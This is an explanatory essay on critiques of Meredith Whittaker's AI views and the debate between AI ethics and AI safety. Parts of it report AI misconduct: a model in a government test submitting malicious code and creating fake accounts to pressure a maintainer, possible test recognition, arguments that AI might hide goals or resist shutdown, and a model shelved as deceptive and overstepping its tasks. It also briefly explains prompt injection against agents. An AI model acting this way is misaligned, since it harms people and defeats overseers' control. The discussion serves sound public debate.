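# Criticisms of Meredith Whittaker's views on AI, and her replies

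## What does Meredith Whittaker say about AI, and how influential is she in AI ethics?

Meredith Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the messaging app Signal, and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. She is among the best-known critics of the AI industry. She argues that today's AI grew out of the business of collecting data about people, and that warnings of human extinction from AI have no scientific basis and suit the companies that build it. She also warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting in other programs such as a browser or a calendar, endanger private messaging. Critics have objected to all of these views, some naming her and others disputing the same positions without mentioning her.

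### From Google to Signal

Whittaker studied literature and joined Google in 2006 in a temporary, entry-level job, without a computer science degree, according to Oslobođenje's *Prava pretnja je nesmotrena upotreba veštačke inteligencije, a ne sama AI* (2026), the Serbian text of a BBC interview. She stayed for 13 years. According to the AI Now Institute, she rose to run teams of engineers and product staff, set up a unit called the Open Research Group, and helped start M-Lab, a network that measures internet performance and publishes the results.

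Whittaker became interested in AI in about 2013, when she controlled a budget at Google and someone asked her to fund a machine-learning system that would predict genocides. She told TIME in 2023 that she had wanted to know how its builders would define a genocide, and what would happen if the system influenced events on the basis of sloppy data. She began to read about AI and soon concluded that it relied on amounts of data and computing power that only the richest technology companies had. Much of what she has said since builds on that conclusion.

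In 2017 she and the researcher Kate Crawford founded AI Now at New York University. Late that year a colleague told her about Project Maven, a contract under which the US Defense Department would use Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Whittaker wrote the staff letter against it, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." In it, employees asked the company to pull out and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it. By June 2018 it had more than 4,000, and at least a dozen employees had resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, then told her staff that the contract would expire in March 2019 with no follow-on. Whittaker has since described the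 contract as cancelled, which slightly overstates the win because Google let the 18-month deal run to its end.

She also helped organise the walkout of 1 November 2018, in which more than 20,000 employees and contractors left their desks to protest against Google's handling of sexual harassment. The figure comes from the organisers (Segarra, 2018, *More Than 20,000 Google Employees Participated in Walkout Over Sexual Harassment Policy*). Whittaker left the company in July 2019. She says Google retaliated against her and forced her out; Google denied retaliating and says she chose to go.

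From November 2021 she advised Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. In September 2022 she became president of Signal, a post the organisation created for her. Its messaging app uses end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Whittaker works in AI ethics, the research and advocacy community that deals mainly with harms AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance, labour abuse and the concentration of corporate power. The AI safety community worries mainly about severe harm from highly capable AI, including loss of human control. Many of its members speak of existential risk, which is the risk that AI will kill humanity or permanently end humanity's control of its future.

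The AI ethics and AI safety communities quarrelled in public in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, but many who worked on AI policy objected strongly. In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, Thorburn and colleagues (2023) saw the dispute as a sign of a growing conflict between identities, and described the stereotype of each side in order to argue against it. In these stereotypes, people in AI ethics see social problems rooted in human prejudice and regard the excitement over recent AI as hype, while people in AI safety see a technical problem, the difficulty of writing human goals into code, and think the excitement is justified.

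AI ethics and AI safety researchers both have real grievances. Ethics researchers complain that their warnings were ignored and their work was short of funds, and that some of them lost their jobs at companies that now spend heavily on AI safety. Some also resented a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023 to warn that AI could surpass and destroy humanity. He said on CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Safety researchers complain that people mock them instead of arguing with them, and that colleagues fear for their careers if they voice worries about existential risk.

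Thorburn and colleagues think the AI safety and AI ethics communities disagree mostly about how likely AI is to become uncontrollable. AI safety researchers generally think continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while the common view in AI ethics is that the chance of this happening in the foreseeable future is negligible. Many other disagreements follow from this one, including those over urgency, money, regulation and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. But both communities think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, both want to address competitive pressure and weak accountability, and many people hold some views from each. The communities' names are also misleading. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that discrimination isn't a safety matter for the people it hurts.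 And some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are longtermists, who give great weight to the far future and whom the stereotype would place in the safety community rather than in ethics.

A 2026 dispute at Google illustrates the overlap. The company agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) quoted Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind scientist who works on AI alignment, a central topic of AI safety. Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called its terms "shameful". He objected that Google had kept no veto over how the military used its models, an objection that would have fit Whittaker's 2018 campaign.

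### Her three claims

Whittaker argues that AI grew out of the surveillance business. In June 2023 she told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that the AI boom was part of a "surveillance derivative" business. In her account, companies that made their money from information about their users had accumulated the vast stores of data and the computers that large AI models need. This put them in the best position to dominate AI, which in turn extends their reach into other markets and into people's lives. Her preferred remedy is therefore privacy laws that limit what companies may collect, which would also deprive them of the raw material for bigger models.

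Whittaker dismisses existential risk from AI outright. In October 2026 she told the BBC that the fear of AI turning against humanity had no scientific grounding. She said the risk from AI was very real but lay in careless use, and cited a CNN report that a chatbot in use at a US intelligence agency had invented information about a Chinese ship. She usually makes two further claims alongside this dismissal. The distraction claim is that existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. In the week Hinton left Google, she said in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that such talk was "distracting us from what's real on the ground". The industry-interest claim is that extinction warnings benefit AI companies by making their products look powerful and by steering regulation. A month after the Fast Company article, she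 argued that companies would have to change how they do business to act on Gebru's warnings, whereas Hinton's warnings place the danger in the far future and require no such change.

Her warning about AI agents is the most recent of these claims and the closest to her job. In a November 2025 interview for *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025), she called agents an "existential threat" to secure messaging. An agent that arranges a dinner with friends would need to see the user's Signal contacts and messages. Encryption protects those messages as they travel between phones, but the agent reads them on the phone in plain text, and so can anyone who subverts the agent. One way to subvert it is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent carries them out. Whittaker mainly objects to companies building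 agents into the operating system, where an app's developers can do little about them. *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 she was calling Microsoft's Copilot agents a backdoor.

### Her influence on AI ethics

Whittaker's influence is easiest to document in the institutions she has helped to build or advise. AI Now has published research on the social effects of AI since 2017 and still lists her as its chief adviser. She testified on AI to committees of the US House of Representatives in June 2019 and January 2020. She held a senior post at the FTC while the agency was considering how corporate concentration affects AI's harms. According to AI Now's biography, she has also advised the White House, the Federal Communications Commission, New York City and the European Parliament. These roles show that officials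 wanted to hear from her, but not what they did with her advice. Whittaker says there was strong resistance at the FTC from industry lobbyists and some of the staff.

Within AI ethics, Whittaker emphasizes power more than bias. Much of the field's early work measured bias. Joy Buolamwini, for instance, documented racial bias in facial recognition. Whittaker cites that work with approval, but in her 2020 testimony on the same technology she argued that bias was not the core concern, and warned that technical audits could serve to justify a system without addressing who uses it on whom. A company can reduce a system's error rate for dark-skinned faces and still sell it to the police. For someone concerned mainly with power, that fix may even make matters worse, since it removes the most obvious reason to refuse the product.

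The same emphasis runs through her writing. She and Nantina Vgontzas argued in *The Nation* in January 2021 for a tech politics based on organised labour, and later that year AI Now listed her essay *The Steep Cost of Capture*, on the industry's hold over academic AI research. Both came out well before ChatGPT. In February 2026 AI Now and two partner organisations published a series of interviews ahead of an international AI summit in India. Hers was on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify. Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, grants that such models have uses. A factory can run one on its own machines and keep its data confidential, and researchers can examine the training data where developers release it. But she denies that open models spread power, because building and running large models still takes more data, labour and infrastructure than most have, and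 the big companies keep their distribution networks and their ability to set standards. She directs the argument at governments outside the US and China that hope open models will give them independence. The piece is good evidence that AI Now still gives her themes a prominent place, but weaker evidence that others have adopted them, since the words are hers.

Much of her influence on Google has faded. After the Maven protest, the company pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but it removed the pledge in February 2025. When close to 600 employees signed a letter against the classified Pentagon deal in 2026, management told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The number of signatories later grew to around a thousand. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, attributed the difference from the Maven protest to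 layoffs and to the company's closing of the internal mailing lists and social network that employees had used to organise. Maven also continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took it over, and the US military used it in the 2026 war with Iran.

EPIC's *Meredith Whittaker*, an official biography published by a US privacy organisation, credits her scholarly work with having "helped shape global AI policy" and shifted the public narrative towards the surveillance practices and concentrated resources behind AI. The profile names no law or policy that she shaped, though the claim may be right. The Internet Governance Forum's *Ms. Meredith Whittaker* contains an identical sentence, so the two pages almost certainly draw on one text and count as one source. TIME's choice of her for its 2023 list of the hundred most influential people in AI is an outside judgement, but a magazine's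 editors are better placed to judge prominence than a scholar's effect on a field.

Many people now make the same arguments as Whittaker, but this does not show that they learned them from her. In April 2026, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argued that AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks, much as cigarette makers in the 1950s answered damaging science with calls for more research. A few weeks later, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna attacked a US senator's panel on AI's existential threat in an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026). Such arguments were already common in 2023. Thorburn and colleagues' references for that year include a *Nature* editorial against talk of AI doomsday, a post by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson on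 OpenAI's "anti-regulatory intent", and a newspaper report in which Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain who is not part of the AI ethics community, accused big technology companies of lying about extinction. Any of these critics could have reached their views without Whittaker. Showing her influence would take citations, acknowledgements or a policy document that traces back to her work.

Thorburn and colleagues also disagree with one part of Whittaker's claim about industry interests. They agree that talk of existential risk helps companies recruit, attract investment and influence regulation, but they think well-meaning academics and campaigners can serve those interests unintentionally, and they want the two communities to work together. Whittaker was harsher that June about the pause letter and a second statement on extinction risk. She said she had signed neither because she did not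 believe they were made in good faith, since some of the signatories had the power to stop the work themselves.

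## Is she wrong to dismiss catastrophic risk from AI?

Whittaker rejects the risk of AI takeover, in which a highly capable system pursues goals of its own and people can no longer stop it, but she does not dismiss catastrophic risk as a whole. Catastrophic risk covers very large-scale harm by any route, including misuse, accident, war and loss of control, and she warns about several of these herself. Critics say that people who reject the takeover risk rarely answer the arguments for it. They also dispute the claims that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and serves the AI companies.

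### The argument for AI takeover

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes Whittaker's description of existential risk from AI as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, he writes, there is a strong case for spending the money and attention elsewhere. He thinks she is wrong, and sets out the argument she would have to refute.

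Häggström's first premise is that people can build a machine vastly better than any human at the mental skills needed to take over the world. Evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, and engineers can imitate that process while also studying the brain, so he sees no reason why they should stop at the human level. He considers the claim that only living things can be intelligent extremely speculative. His second premise, about which he is much less certain, is that this could happen fairly soon. The most careful forecast of 2020 put the median date about three decades away, while by 2024 many people in and around the leading labs expected it within ten years. He pays particular attention to AI research, because a system that could do it well would speed up the development of its successors.

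Häggström's third premise is that such a system may end up with goals that conflict with human welfare unless developers take great care. He relies on two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could pursue something worthless. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals are useful whatever the final goal is, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping people from changing that final goal. The system may therefore hide its goals until it is strong enough to act on them. It would not need robots, since it could persuade or deceive people into doing the physical work.

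Häggström concedes that the premise about goals is "not literally proven", though he thinks it has enough support that ignoring it would be foolish. He complains that AI ethicists rarely say which step of the argument is wrong, and that their arguments fail when they do. He offers little evidence for this. His one worked example is a debate he took part in, and he places himself mostly in the AI safety community. But the first complaint does apply to Whittaker's usual wording, because calling a fear unscientific doesn't identify a false premise.

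Her wording can mean two things. If she means that no tested theory predicts a takeover, she has a good case, because nobody can run the experiment and the two theses are philosophical arguments about machines that do not yet exist. If she means that there is no relevant evidence at all, her position has become hard to defend, because researchers now observe some of the worrying behaviour in real systems.

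The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described one such case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a test in July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When its staff replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked no less often. When they asked it about such an attack separately, it often described the attack as harmful.

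The incident supports part of Häggström's third premise. A model can identify an action as harmful and take it anyway, so teaching a model what people value doesn't guarantee that it will act accordingly. The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left its internet access on, and deceiving one maintainer is very far from overpowering everyone who could shut the system down. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test. Whittaker could also cite the incident in support of her own view, since people chose to run a model on the live internet without its safeguards, which is arguably careless use.

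### Careless use as her alternative

Whittaker's main example of careless use in her October 2026 BBC interview was the false report about a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The intelligence report circulated in the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran, and said that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

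Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) summarises how CNN's sources explained the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it on. Military aircraft were in the air, and two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, when officials looked more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced the report.

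Whittaker told the BBC that the US had nearly gone to war with China, which goes a little further than the evidence. One anonymous source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but officials found the mistake before the operation began, and nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The case still fits her argument well, because the chatbot had no hostile goal and the danger came from people who trusted it.

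She also concluded from this that no standard would allow anyone to call such a system superintelligent, according to Mohan (2026) in *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'*, the Portuguese version of the interview. That is true, but Häggström's argument concerns systems that developers may build later. He had already answered a similar objection from a critic who listed GPT-4's reasoning mistakes, replying that humans make such mistakes too. A system can also be unreliable at one task and dangerously good at another.

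Whittaker's second example was the US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. According to Oslobođenje, she said the strike had relied on outdated intelligence that marked the school as a military target, and on Project Maven, the targeting system whose early development at Google she had opposed. Palantir, which now supplies the system, replied that there was no evidence its software was to blame and that it was not responsible for the data in it. One of its executives had said earlier that a human always makes the final decision.

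The published evidence supports what she says about the intelligence more than what she says about the AI. Military Times cites preliminary findings that US Central Command drew up the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. For *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) spoke to former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed human analysts. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on a target list for years, and reviewers missed a new wall and a separate entrance in the satellite images. An internet search could have revealed the school. Albergotti concludes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error.

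The technology may still have played a part. The same software helped the US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and Albergotti reports concern that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed at which machines compile targets. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned Albergotti about people relying too heavily on machine outputs. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes Shanahan as saying that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a profession over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If he is right, the shortage of people skilled enough to check targets came before the AI. The US military has still not published its findings, so nobody outside it can say whether the speed of the campaign contributed to the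 mistake.

Both of Whittaker's examples could lead to catastrophe. An armed clash between the US and China could escalate into a war between nuclear powers, and a targeting system that repeats one error a thousand times could kill very large numbers of people. Many AI safety researchers study this kind of misuse and accident alongside AI takeover. Her examples therefore don't undercut the case for catastrophic risk from AI, and the one about the Chinese ship is a good reason to believe in it. She and Häggström disagree about whether the machine itself could become the adversary.

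### The distraction claim

Whittaker also objects to the attention that AI takeover receives. The distraction claim assumes that attention is fixed, and Häggström explains why it might not be. If AI safety and AI ethics share a fixed pool of attention and money, any gain for safety is a loss for ethics. But publicity for AI safety might convince people that AI's effects on society matter in general, which would enlarge the pool and could leave ethics with more than before. Evidence is needed to settle which of these happens.

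Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi looked for such evidence in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK, published in PNAS in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, then answered questions about their concerns. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout, so their concern about immediate harms was high enough for a drop to be possible.

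This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which frightening stories make people worry less about other problems. It is weaker evidence about institutions. The participants read a few headlines and answered soon afterwards, and they could worry about a second problem without neglecting the first. A parliamentary committee has limited time, so an afternoon spent on extinction leaves less for facial recognition.

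Häggström cites two earlier studies. In one, an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety concerns became more willing to support action on problems in AI ethics. The other, from December 2023 and now mainly of historical interest, quoted Whittaker's ghost-story remark among the claims it tested. It used Google searches from January 2022 onwards. Its model assumes that general interest in AI drives both searches about existential risk and searches about a particular critic or harm. It removes that shared influence and attributes what remains to interest in existential risk.

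The study measured results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each series normally varies. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for Whittaker rose by an estimated 0.1, with a 95% interval from -0.06 to 0.35. The data are consistent with a small gain, no effect or a very slight loss. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation, rose by 0.3. Searches about copyright fell by 0.3, and those for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, with an interval that just excludes zero. The author admitted that the model probably left out other causes. For example, Hinton's resignation put both extinction risk and critics of that concern in the news. Attention to Whittaker also differs from attention to her causes, since a journalist may ask her about extinction but not about surveillance.

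Evidence on funding and law from that period is mixed. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a three-year grant of $1.33 million, larger than any it had given the group before. That November ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations plan grants many months ahead, and may have settled some of these before extinction became a popular subject. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later fits Whittaker's complaint better. Three of its four roundtables on risk were on subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. None of this shows what governments and foundations would have done if nobody had been talking about extinction.

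Whittaker also raised a moral objection in her May 2023 Fast Company interview. Hinton had just said that Gebru's concerns were less existentially serious than his. Whittaker found it stunning that anyone could say this of harms that fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers. She suggested he meant that those harms did not threaten his own existence. She was also disappointed that he had not stood up for Gebru and other critics when they took risks inside Google.

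Her objection works well against the word "existential", since a person who loses a livelihood or spends years in prison because of a faulty system may reasonably feel that the technical meaning leaves them out. It works less well against Hinton's position, because someone can rank one harm below another and still act on both. Häggström quotes a later statement in which Hinton again ranked replacement by smarter machines as the more serious threat, but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". The people Whittaker wants to protect would also die in an extinction, so concern for them cannot by itself show that the risk deserves less attention. That depends on how likely extinction is, which brings the dispute back to Häggström's premises.

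### The industry-interest claim

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies kept building more powerful models. Häggström, who takes the risk seriously, says that their leaders give "at least lip service" to safety while racing ahead. Whittaker's explanation is that the warnings advertise the product and let the companies shape the rules. Gebru made a similar argument in October 2026, in an interview for *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman 2026). She said existing laws should hold the companies liable, and called what they were doing instead "a ploy for regulatory capture", an attempt by an industry to control its own regulation.

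Whittaker's most developed work on the subject is *Mind the Gap*, a 2024 paper with Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West. It concerns the fear that AI will help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The three argue that policymakers' focus on this hypothetical danger has hidden how armed forces already use commercial AI models to gather intelligence, conduct surveillance and choose targets. Regulation built around weapons of mass destruction tends to set thresholds for computing power or restrict the release of models. Neither measure stops a military from using a commercial chatbot to analyse intelligence. They also warn that commercial models contain personal data that could help an adversary find targets, and that using these models gives attackers new ways into military systems. They propose keeping military AI separate from commercial models and personal data.

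This paper warned that failures in military intelligence could cause escalation between states. The warning looks prescient, because about eighteen months later one such failure nearly did so in the Chinese ship incident. CNN could not determine whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot, though a former senior official said that the government's internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones. But the paper shows that there is a gap in policy more convincingly than it explains why. Governments could have left this gap because they wanted military AI themselves, whether or not anyone had warned them about bioweapons.

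The companies' lobbying is harder to fit into Whittaker's account. If they warned of catastrophe to get regulation that suited them, we would expect them to welcome bills about catastrophe. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have made developers take precautions against mass casualties and other extreme harms, and the governor vetoed it. The following year California passed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Meta and OpenAI lobbied against that too, according to TechCrunch, while Anthropic endorsed it. Whittaker could answer that companies like to talk about regulation in general but resist any particular law that binds them. That may well be true, but then their warnings serve mainly as publicity. It would also be a mistake to treat both support for a bill and opposition to it as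 proof of the same scheme, because then no behaviour could count against it.

Decisions that hurt a company's business are better evidence of whether it takes safety seriously. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for release in October 2026, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A company that used safety only as advertising would have had little reason to hold back a finished product. The harm to its business was limited, though, because OpenAI released a successor in November.

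Many of the people who issue warnings also have no product to sell. Hinton left Google before he spoke out, and Häggström is an academic. On 9 September 2026 CNN's *What We Know with Max Foster* (2026) covered a researcher who had left Anthropic and warned that AI might kill humanity. That evening PBS News Hour (2026) opened with what appears to be the same resignation, and described the researcher's fear that companies were ignoring potentially catastrophic risks in a race for profit. Whittaker has a similar view of the companies, but the researcher also believes the warnings.

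A motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Lock companies profit from warnings about burglary, but burglary is still a real risk. A motive does reduce the weight of someone's word, so it is sensible to discount a chief executive's estimate of how powerful the company's product will become. The same discount doesn't apply to a test by a government institute or to an argument that anyone can check. Whittaker's suspicion is therefore a good reason to look for independent evidence, but not to assume what that evidence will show.

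Opponents of regulation have made the same argument about motives. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen compared the AI debate to Prohibition. Sincere Baptists had campaigned for the ban on alcohol, and bootleggers had profited from it. In his view, AI executives who wanted regulatory barriers were the bootleggers. He concluded that companies should build AI as fast as they can, whereas Whittaker wants the law to restrict the data they collect because she sees AI as a surveillance business. People who share the suspicion about motives can therefore support opposite policies, so it is not a reason to choose one over the other. Andreessen's firm also invests in AI companies, so a reader who rejected arguments because of who profits from them would have to reject his as well.

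Häggström counts Andreessen among the accelerationists, who fear that too much caution will delay AI's benefits. He wants people working on AI ethics and AI safety to unite against them. But in a public debate in June 2023, the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued alongside the accelerationist Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that AI posed no existential threat.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) take a position between Whittaker's and Häggström's. Unlike Whittaker, they expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They do not assume, as Häggström does, that this leads to superintelligence. They think AI will affect the world only as fast as people and organisations change, and they see a widening gap between AI's abilities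 on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want institutional reform, and consider society's ability to withstand failures the most neglected defence. Strengthening it would help against the outcomes each side fears. If the military had required someone to trace an AI-written report back to its sources before acting on it, it would probably never have launched aircraft in response to the false report about the Chinese ship.

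## Does surveillance explain every AI system?

Surveillance explains some AI systems far better than others. It is central to targeted advertising and face recognition, and it accounts for part of how companies make and run language models, but it has little to do with a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. At a conference in 2023, Whittaker said that "AI is a surveillance technology". Her statement covers all of these systems, and whether it is true depends on how one interprets it.

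### From advertising to AI

In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, a keynote to computer-security researchers, Whittaker (2024) traced the AI boom to US policy in the 1990s. She gave the same account in Copenhagen in August 2026. In 1997 the Clinton administration published a framework for online commerce that endorsed advertising as the way to fund it and put no limits on what private companies could learn about their users. Advertisers want to know whom they are reaching, so the policy rewarded companies for collecting data. Whittaker relies here on Matthew Crain's historical work. She stresses that the government had other options, including subscriptions and public funding, and that some of its advisers had warned about privacy.

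Google, Meta and a few others then collected vast amounts of data and built the computers to process it. In the early 2010s researchers showed that neural network methods from the late 1980s could do new things with enough data and computing power. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting huge numbers of internal connections. The advertising companies realised that they already owned the data and computers, and they could use the results immediately to target ads and order news feeds. In the last step of Whittaker's account, the race to build bigger models gives these companies a reason to collect still more data.

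Whittaker's evidence for the turning point is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Google soon hired the three researchers who created it, and Meta hired Yann LeCun, whose work in the 1980s it built on. But AlexNet came from the University of Toronto. The researchers trained it on two video-game graphics cards, using ImageNet, an academic collection of photographs from the web. Many of these had been on sites funded by advertising, but the photographs' owners had published them, and no advertising company supplied the computers. Whittaker's history therefore explains who came to dominate AI better than why AI began to work.

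She sometimes makes a stronger claim. In a 2024 speech in Hamburg, quoted by the magazine HOLO, she said that the AI craze came from a "toxic surveillance business model" and not from novel scientific approaches. That goes too far, because nearly all of today's language models depend on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2024) criticised a different part of the keynote. In the 1990s he sued the US government for the right to publish an encryption program, a case Whittaker mentions. She argued that the campaign to legalise strong encryption, which succeeded in 1999, ended up trading privacy for encryption and helped bring in mass corporate surveillance. Bernstein's post, *The sins of the 90s*, objects that she gives no mechanism for this and points out that Facebook's early connections were unencrypted. Whittaker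 does offer a mechanism, that online shopping needed encryption to protect payments, but it explains surveillance by shops better than surveillance by a social network funded by advertising. Her account of AI doesn't depend on this claim about encryption, though, because it rests on the 1997 decision about advertising.

Whittaker's second argument is that AI also surveils people by inference. A model can infer something that a person never knowingly disclosed, and a company or government can then treat the guess as fact. In *AI is a surveillance technology, says Signal boss*, Maruccia reports Whittaker's example of a camera that supposedly reads emotions from a passer-by's face. An employer or border officer can base a decision on that reading even if it is wrong.

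Language models can make such guesses too. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this on Reddit posts in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). The best model inferred traits such as the writer's location, income and sex with up to 85% accuracy. A model trained entirely on licensed text could make the same guesses, so the argument from inference doesn't depend on Whittaker's historical account.

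### Origin, training and use

"AI is surveillance" can mean that the data, money and computers of surveillance companies produced the current AI boom, that nobody can build current AI models without data gathered through surveillance, or that AI systems either watch people or draw conclusions about them.

Whittaker has put forward versions of all three. Her keynote is mainly about origin, and the emotion-reading camera is about use. On training, eNCA's *AI relies on mass surveillance, warns Signal boss* quotes her as saying in 2024 that today's AI technologies are "reliant on mass surveillance". She was more careful in a Slate interview excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, where she said the big companies' training data came from surveillance "or some variant of the surveillance business model".

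Evidence for one thesis does not establish the others. The internet grew out of a US military research project, but a recipe website is not a military technology. Similarly, an AI system can exist because of advertising money without ever processing information about people. A police force could train a face-recognition system on photographs of paid volunteers and then use it to track protesters. The use thesis would be true of that system, but the training thesis would be false.

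Few critics of the surveillance account name Whittaker. The most direct is Daniel Castro (2023), in *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. He compares AI to binoculars, which people can use to spy or to watch wildlife. His examples include predicting a drug's toxicity from its chemistry, planning crops from weather forecasts and working out when factory machines need maintenance. These uses refute the use thesis as a claim about all AI. His example of software that finds tumours in medical images is weaker because the software learns from patients' scans. None of his examples counts against the origin thesis, since a technology with many harmless uses could still have come out of the advertising business.

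Castro also complains that campaigners define surveillance technology so broadly that it includes laptops and televisions. He is right that "AI is surveillance" becomes trivial if any handling of personal information counts. The sociologist David Lyon defines surveillance more narrowly, as systematic attention to personal details "for purposes of influence, management, protection or direction". Ad targeting fits that definition, but copying a novel to train a language model does not. Castro is less convincing when he says that privacy activists attack AI to stay relevant. Like Whittaker's claim that extinction warnings serve the AI companies, this is an argument from motive and proves little.

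### Five kinds of system

| System | Whose data trained it | Who sees the user's data | Who controls the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | Biologists who published their results | Google, if the user works through its website; otherwise nobody | Google for training; users can run a version themselves |
| Language model used online | Authors and people who posted on the web, sometimes also users | The company that runs it | That company and its cloud supplier |
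| Theorem prover in a formal language | Mathematicians and programmers, then the system's own attempts | The developer, but the data are mathematics | Usually a large laboratory |
| Open-weight model on one's own computer | The same sources as other language models | Nobody else, if it runs offline | The developer for training, the user afterwards |
| Advertising or face recognition | People whom companies track or photograph | The platform, or a customer such as the police | A large platform for most advertising; sometimes a small firm for face recognition |

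AlphaFold is the clearest counterexample to the training and use theses. Google DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment and deposited in a public archive. It infers the shapes of molecules, not information about people. The origin thesis still has some force, because Google paid for the work and earns most of its money from advertising. But the advertising business didn't supply the data, so the link to surveillance is much weaker than the one Whittaker's phrase describes.

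A theorem prover needs even less from the public once its training has started. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Because these checks show whether each attempt is correct, the system can generate most of its own training material, although it began with a network trained on code and mathematical text written by people. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaGo Zero, used no human examples and learned the board game Go by playing against itself. *Data, Compute, Labour* (Srnicek, 2020) cites an estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, so a system that needs no personal data can still be too expensive for nearly everyone to build.

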